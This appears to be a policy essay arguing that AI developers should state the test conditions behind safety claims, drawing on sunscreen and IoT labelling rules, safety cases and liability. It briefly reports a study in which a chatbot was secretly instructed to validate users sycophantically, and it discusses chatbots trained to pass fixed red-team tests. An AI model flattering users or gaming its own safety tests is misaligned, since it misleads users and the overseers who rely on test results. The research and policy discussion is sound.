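The fire congress of 1903 used a similar layout, giving the public a time and specialists a table. *Ask the Experts* (2020) tried a two-part label for internet-connected security cameras, with a short version on the box and a longer one online that buyers could reach by scanning a code, and interviewed 15 consumers about it. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people about four designs. Participants first thought that labels with more information would help them more, but after using the labels to compare products, they moved towards designs that took less effort. That shift is a reason to put the short line first.

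### The argument in five premises

1. A safety claim holds only under certain conditions.
2. Readers cannot work out those conditions from the claim.
3. Stating the conditions helps people choose, or makes companies easier to hold to account.
4. Companies can state the conditions well enough now.
5. The benefits exceed the costs.

If all five premises are true, companies should state the threat conditions. Only one of the third premise's two halves has to be true, which matters because the evidence for them differs.

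### Whether safety always depends on conditions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) support the first premise in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they argue that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from its setting, and want developers to write "conditional claims" that include the context and the assumptions about what the model can do.

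Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for material that is harmful in any context. A promise never to produce such material still needs conditions, because whether an attacker can get it out of the system depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

A stronger counterexample is a product that lacks the part needed for an action. A chatbot with no connection to an email account, for example, cannot send an email, whoever asks. But this is true only of that set-up, and would stop being true if the company added an email tool. Anthropic's proofs about software libraries are also conditional, because they hold for inputs below a stated size.

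### Whether readers can guess the conditions

A survey of 6,482 consumers suggests that many buyers assume the best when they lack information about a product. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020), security was the third most important kind of information for people buying a connected device, such as a smart speaker. Among those who did not rank it in their top four, 72 percent said they expected devices on the market to have security built in already. Many devices on sale at the time still had basic flaws such as default passwords.

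A label's meaning is hard to guess even when the label includes a number. In the United States, a "water resistant" sunscreen has to keep its labelled sun protection factor (SPF), a measure of protection against sunburn, after 40 minutes in water. *Sunscreen lotions in the dermatological prescription* describes European guidelines that also use 40 minutes but only require the sunscreen to keep more than half its SPF. An SPF 50 sunscreen could fall to 26 and still qualify in Europe. A tourist who knew about the 40 minutes would have no reason to suspect that the amount of SPF required afterwards was different.

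A large customer, such as a bank buying a chatbot for its staff, can ask the developer for test reports and refuse to sign without them. The second premise is therefore weaker for banks than for parents, although a bank's staff still need to know which questions to ask.

### "Waterproof" sunscreen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates sunscreen as a drug, called "waterproof" misleading in 1993 and 1999, but sellers kept using it. The agency's *Labeling and effectiveness testing sunscreen drug products for over-the-counter human use* (2011) banned the word, along with "sweatproof" and "sunblock", and described these terms as exaggerations that the FDA did not think anyone could substantiate.

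In 2007 the FDA proposed labeling sunscreens "water resistant" if they kept their SPF for 40 minutes in water and "very water resistant" if they kept it for 80 minutes, with the times elsewhere on the package. In 2011 it dropped "very" and moved the times to the front, as "water resistant (40 minutes)" or "water resistant (80 minutes)". It reasoned that a swimmer can't tell from "very water resistant" how long the protection lasts.

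The rule also has an equivalent of the "not tested" line. Sunscreens with an SPF below 15, and those that fail a test for protection across a broad range of ultraviolet light, must carry a warning that the product has been shown "only to help prevent sunburn, not skin cancer or early skin aging".

But the FDA did not put every measurement on the front. It replaced a proposed four-star grade for protection against UVA, one of the two main kinds of ultraviolet light that reach the skin, with a pass or fail because people might find stars next to an SPF number confusing. So the rule supports stating one important condition in plain units, but not printing every laboratory result.

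The rule is also weak evidence that people understand such labels. Some companies and other respondents asked the FDA to test the 2007 proposal on consumers first. The agency agreed that such data could be useful but decided it didn't need them, because the final label was simpler and "broad spectrum" was already a familiar term. The rule therefore includes no data on how many swimmers take "80 minutes" to mean 80 minutes in the sun, although the directions also tell them to reapply the sunscreen after using a towel.

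### What people do with labels

One objection to the third premise is that most people will ignore the conditions or misread them. Persoskie, Hennessy and Nelson (2017), in *US Consumers’ Understanding of Nutrition Labels in 2013*, showed 3,185 American adults the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and asked four questions that required simple arithmetic or percentages. On one of the questions, about 24 percent could not work out the answer. Nutrition labels are far more familiar than AI tests, so the public line for a chatbot should not require any arithmetic.

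The best evidence that labels affect choices comes from connected devices. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) tested how people chose between imaginary security cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearable devices. The products differed in price and functions, and some carried a security label. Participants were more likely to choose a labelled device, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for premium functions. They did not spend real money, so the effect in a shop could be smaller.

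The exception for weak security is a problem for voluntary labels. If buyers prefer an unlabelled device to one with a bad label, a company with a bad result will leave the label off. The proposed rule would stop that company from claiming its device is safe, but would not require it to disclose the result.

Johnson and colleagues also review research on food and energy labels, which found that people understand informational labels least and that grades such as A to G influence purchases more. This counts against the sample label, which gives a result but no grade. A grade would be premature while companies use different tests, because an A from an easy test could rank above a B from a hard one. If companies start using the same test, a consumer group could turn the results into grades and leave the conditions in the table.

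Two experiments with chatbots are less encouraging. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, such as one that advised watering a snake plant every day. Some participants also saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence, such as "high confidence" or "85%", which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right.

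On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator and the answer's actual correctness had similarly small effects on people's judgement. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

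Warren and colleagues had also interviewed eight people about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most said they preferred percentages to words, but percentages earned the least trust in the experiment. The differences were small.

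"4 of 50 requests" avoids some of this confusion because it shows what the testers counted. But readers could still misread it, for instance as the share of all conversations in which the chatbot gives dangerous answers.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects people while they use a chatbot. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot secretly instructed to take their side. In a banner above the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

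The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They did not reliably make participants less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small benefit, but they give no reason to rely on a label to protect someone during a conversation.

However, participants who saw the stronger warnings were slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A label may therefore influence people more when they are choosing a chatbot than when they are already talking to one.

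None of these studies tested a label that named an attacker. The closest in subject, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), examined AI labels that looked like energy and nutrition labels. It found them accessible but noted problems with technical understanding. Its participants came from social media and were probably already interested in AI labels. It is plausible but not yet proven that stating conditions helps the public choose, so regulators should test the sample label on ordinary buyers before requiring anything like it.

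### Accountability, and training to the test

Accountability is a stronger reason to state test conditions, because it does not depend on most people reading the label. A journalist, competitor or regulator can read the table and repeat the test. Workado's accuracy figure, for example, was easier to challenge than the word "safe" is in Florida's case against OpenAI.

Companies would prepare for the test. *Sunscreen Label Marketing Towards Pediatric Populations* catalogued 410 sunscreens, of which 379 claimed to be water resistant. Of those, 371 claimed 80 minutes, seven claimed 40 and one claimed 30, a time the FDA's rule doesn't provide for. The stated time is now almost useless for choosing between products. That may not be a failure, because swimmers gained if makers improved their products to reach 80 minutes. The count alone can't show whether that happened, because it has no figures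 from before the rule.

Training to the test helps customers only if it also improves the product in ordinary use. A sunscreen that stays on for 80 minutes in a laboratory bath will probably last reasonably well in a pool, but a chatbot that has learned to refuse 50 test requests may still answer others. To make training to the test harder, testers can keep the requests secret, replace them for each test and let attackers adapt. A label that names a kind of attacker is also harder to train for than one that names a fixed list of prompts.

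The developer could also choose a weak tester or, like Arconic with its panels, arrange the test to get a pass. The table therefore names who ran the test and who paid, and lists earlier results. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the list is complete.

### Precise numbers from imprecise tests

The fourth premise is that companies can state conditions well enough now. Critics could reply that "4 of 50" will look like an engineering measurement when it is closer to a rough estimate. Suppose that, in the long run, testers succeed on 10 percent of requests against each of two chatbots. In tests of 50 requests each, the two results would differ by at least two successes about 60 percent of the time. A shopper who chose the chatbot with 4 successes over the one with 6 would often be responding to chance.

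Sunscreen still has this problem after decades of standard tests. Diffey (2026), in *A proposal for simplifying the labelling of sunscreens*, reports that 16 of 20 popular sunscreens in Australia failed to reach their expected SPF. Laboratories get widely varying results even when they follow an international protocol and spread the same amount on every volunteer. At home, people apply less than that and spread it unevenly. Diffey therefore calls the number on the bottle meaningless as a guide to how well the sunscreen protects the user.

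Diffey proposes replacing SPF with two categories, such as "low protection" and "high protection". Testers would expose one patch of each volunteer's sunscreen-covered skin to 30 times the ultraviolet dose that slightly reddens that person's bare skin. If at least 80 percent of volunteers showed no redness, the sunscreen would go in the higher category. Diffey calculates that a product would need an average SPF of at least 35 to qualify.

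Reporting only two categories hides the uncertainty without removing it. With ten volunteers, a sunscreen with an average SPF of exactly 35 would miss the higher category about one time in three. A buyer would then see "low protection" on a product that might have passed if tested again. With the sample label's range of 3 to 19 percent, a specialist can at least see that a small difference means little. The public line does not include the range, so companies should not use that line to advertise that they beat a rival by one or two requests.

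Diffey's simulations also show that how people apply sunscreen can matter more than its rating. On a sunny tropical holiday, an SPF 30 sunscreen applied generously protected slightly better than an SPF 50 applied at the usual thickness. The settings a customer chooses for a chatbot could likewise matter more than a small difference between two products' scores, so the public line should include the untested uses.

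An early standard could also lock in a poor test. Woolson warned in 1917 that the fire curve would be hard to change once people had adopted it, and Diffey expects the proposal for sunscreens to fail because of historical practice. The rule on AI claims would reduce this risk by fixing what companies have to state while leaving them free to improve their tests. However, buyers could not easily compare two companies' results. The rule also would not give them a single number for ranking chatbots, though the present tests probably don't justify one.

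AI tests only partly have the five features of a settled test. The fourth premise does not require a settled test, however, because a company already knows most of the facts that would go on the label. The endpoint and the testers' skill are harder to describe, and a table can describe them only roughly.

### The costs

A label could help attackers even if the company keeps its test requests and successful jailbreaks secret. They might start with whatever the label lists as "not tested", and they could compare results across labels to find the chatbot that is easiest to misuse.

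For most harms, information about threat conditions helps buyers more than attackers. An attacker can have a long conversation with a chatbot to see whether its safeguards weaken, but a school can't reasonably test every product this way. Burglary standards already publicly list the kinds of attack they exclude. The balance is different for weapons that could let a single attacker kill many people. For those, a company could give the details to an outside reviewer and publish only the threat condition, the date and whether the system met a fixed limit.

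Testing also costs money. The sample test took 800 hours, which at $50 an hour comes to $40,000, not including pay for the specialists who judged the answers. A large developer could easily afford that, but a two-person company selling a homework helper might not.

The FDA faced a similar problem with small sunscreen makers. It gave products with annual sales below $25,000 an extra year to comply. It also made testing cheaper for everyone by requiring 10 volunteers for the SPF test instead of the 20 it had proposed, and one test of broad-spectrum protection instead of two. Even larger companies needed more time, and Dooley (2012) reports in *The Beat* that the FDA delayed enforcement by six months so that manufacturers could change their labels and finish testing.

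Because the proposed rule sets no minimum test, a small AI company could run a cheap one and describe it accurately. But if testers tried ten requests and failed on all of them, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The company could instead quote the model developer's result and add that nobody had tested the company's own app. Either label would look weaker than a large competitor's, which would put small companies at a disadvantage, but the difference would reflect the evidence behind each label.

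Some companies would stop making safety claims altogether, as Workado did with its accuracy figure. Customers would lose a reassuring word and get nothing in its place. Regulators could require a phrase such as "no safety result published", similar to the "No Performance Determined" entry for British windows, so that customers could at least see that a result was missing.

In the United States, companies might also challenge the rule as a restriction on free speech. Two responses to the FDA's 2007 proposal made this argument against its limits on skin-cancer claims. The FDA answered that such a claim would be misleading if it left out the need for other protection, such as shade and clothing, and that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. An AI regulator would have to show that "safe" without conditions misleads people. That would be easiest when the company already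 had a bad result, and harder when a court could regard "safe" as ordinary sales talk.

Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on the claim. The developer of a widely used chatbot has usually tested it already, so publishing the conditions adds little expense. For a small product with little potential for harm, a full test could cost more than it is worth, and it may be enough to say that nobody has tested it.

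### A minimum bar

In 2019 the British government recommended a rule that shops could sell only connected devices with a security label, but it later chose a different approach. Some of the 60 written responses warned that buyers would become complacent, or that a printed label could not keep up with new threats. The *Response to the consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, objected that the label left the burden of security on consumers.

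The government put the mandatory label on hold. Hogan Lovells (2020), a law firm, attributes this to the complexity of supply chains and the disruption of attaching labels to physical products. Instead, the UK government came to prefer a minimum level of security for every device. Under the UK government's *Secure by design* policy, baseline requirements became law on 29 April 2024. The government's original three were to:

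- give each device a unique password
- provide a public contact for people who find a security flaw
- state the minimum period for which the device will get security updates

The consumer group Which? supported mandatory standards in Which?'s *Call for views* response because its tests had repeatedly found serious flaws in popular devices.

A minimum bar protects people who never read labels, which is a large advantage given Ibrahim and colleagues' results. It also removes the worst products, whereas the labelling rule would let a company sell a dangerous chatbot as long as it made no safety claim.

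But a bar for chatbots would need a threat condition too. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether two cameras have the same password. A regulator can't enforce "the chatbot must not give hacking instructions" until someone specifies who does the asking, for how long, and how many failures are acceptable. The regulator could write "no more than 2 of 50 requests, for amateurs with 40 hours each", which is a sample label with a pass mark. Britain's third requirement is itself a duty to disclose, so the two approaches can work together.

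### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues, who defend this approach, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a chatbot is safe enough for schools, argue that its safeguards stop pupils from getting dangerous help, and offer test results and monitoring records as evidence.

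The sample label doesn't state whether 4 failures out of 50 is acceptable, but a safety case can. Four failures may add little danger if pupils could find the same instructions with a search engine, but even one may be too many if the instructions are hard to find elsewhere. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often have to argue by comparison in this way because there is no fixed standard of correct behaviour. They also found that such arguments may not define what result would be acceptable.

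Safety cases are also better suited to products that change. Many businesses build on a model that another company can update without warning. Lee and colleagues want developers to update the safety case's argument and evidence whenever the system changes, and outside reviewers to check the revised case. A registry would keep each version so that oversight bodies can trace the changes. They based their method on a review of 112 studies and applied it to an AI tool that a government uses to evaluate contract bids.

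The main drawback of a safety case is its length. A regulator can study a long argument, but a parent choosing a homework helper will not. Lee and colleagues also found that organisations use terms such as "robustness claim" differently, so their safety cases are hard to compare. A label could summarise the safety case for the public, while the full document explains why the company considers the result good enough.

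### Liability

Economists and lawyers who favour liability would make companies pay for the harm their products cause. A company that expected to pay would have a reason to look for weaknesses that no regulator had thought of, and could decide which tests were worth the money. Liability can also cover harms that no test covered, while a label can only warn that nobody tested for them.

Liability works poorly when the victim cannot show what caused the harm. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the burglar used a chatbot, let alone which one. Compensation also comes after the damage, and the developer might not have enough money to pay for a very large disaster.

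Labels could make liability work better by recording what the company knew and promised. They could also weaken it if companies treated "not tested: children" as permission to sell an untested product to schools and blame the buyer. Italy fined Apple despite its disclaimer about liquid damage. A labelling law should state that naming an untested use does not excuse a company from responsibility for it, especially if the company advertises the product for that use.

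### Waiting for better tests

People who think AI tests are too immature for labels could point to Britain's regulation of connected devices, which began with a voluntary code in 2018. Experts turned the code into a European standard in 2020. *Government response to the call for views* then said that "the time has come to start to enforce these standards", because internationally accepted standards were in place. Manufacturers had time to prepare, and the law did not depend on a test that only one country used.

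Waiting would keep regulators from endorsing a misleading number and spare companies the cost of tests that researchers may soon replace. But if regulators only wait, companies can keep using "safe" and "robust" without stating test conditions, and customers will be no better informed.

The FDA restricted sunscreen claims while leaving room for later evidence. It banned "waterproof" because it did not think any evidence could support the word. It allows "instant protection" only if the seller first submits enough data and gets approval, because a company might be able to prove that a sunscreen works immediately. A regulator could apply the same distinction to AI by banning "jailbreak-proof" now and allowing "resists jailbreaks" only with a threat condition and a result.
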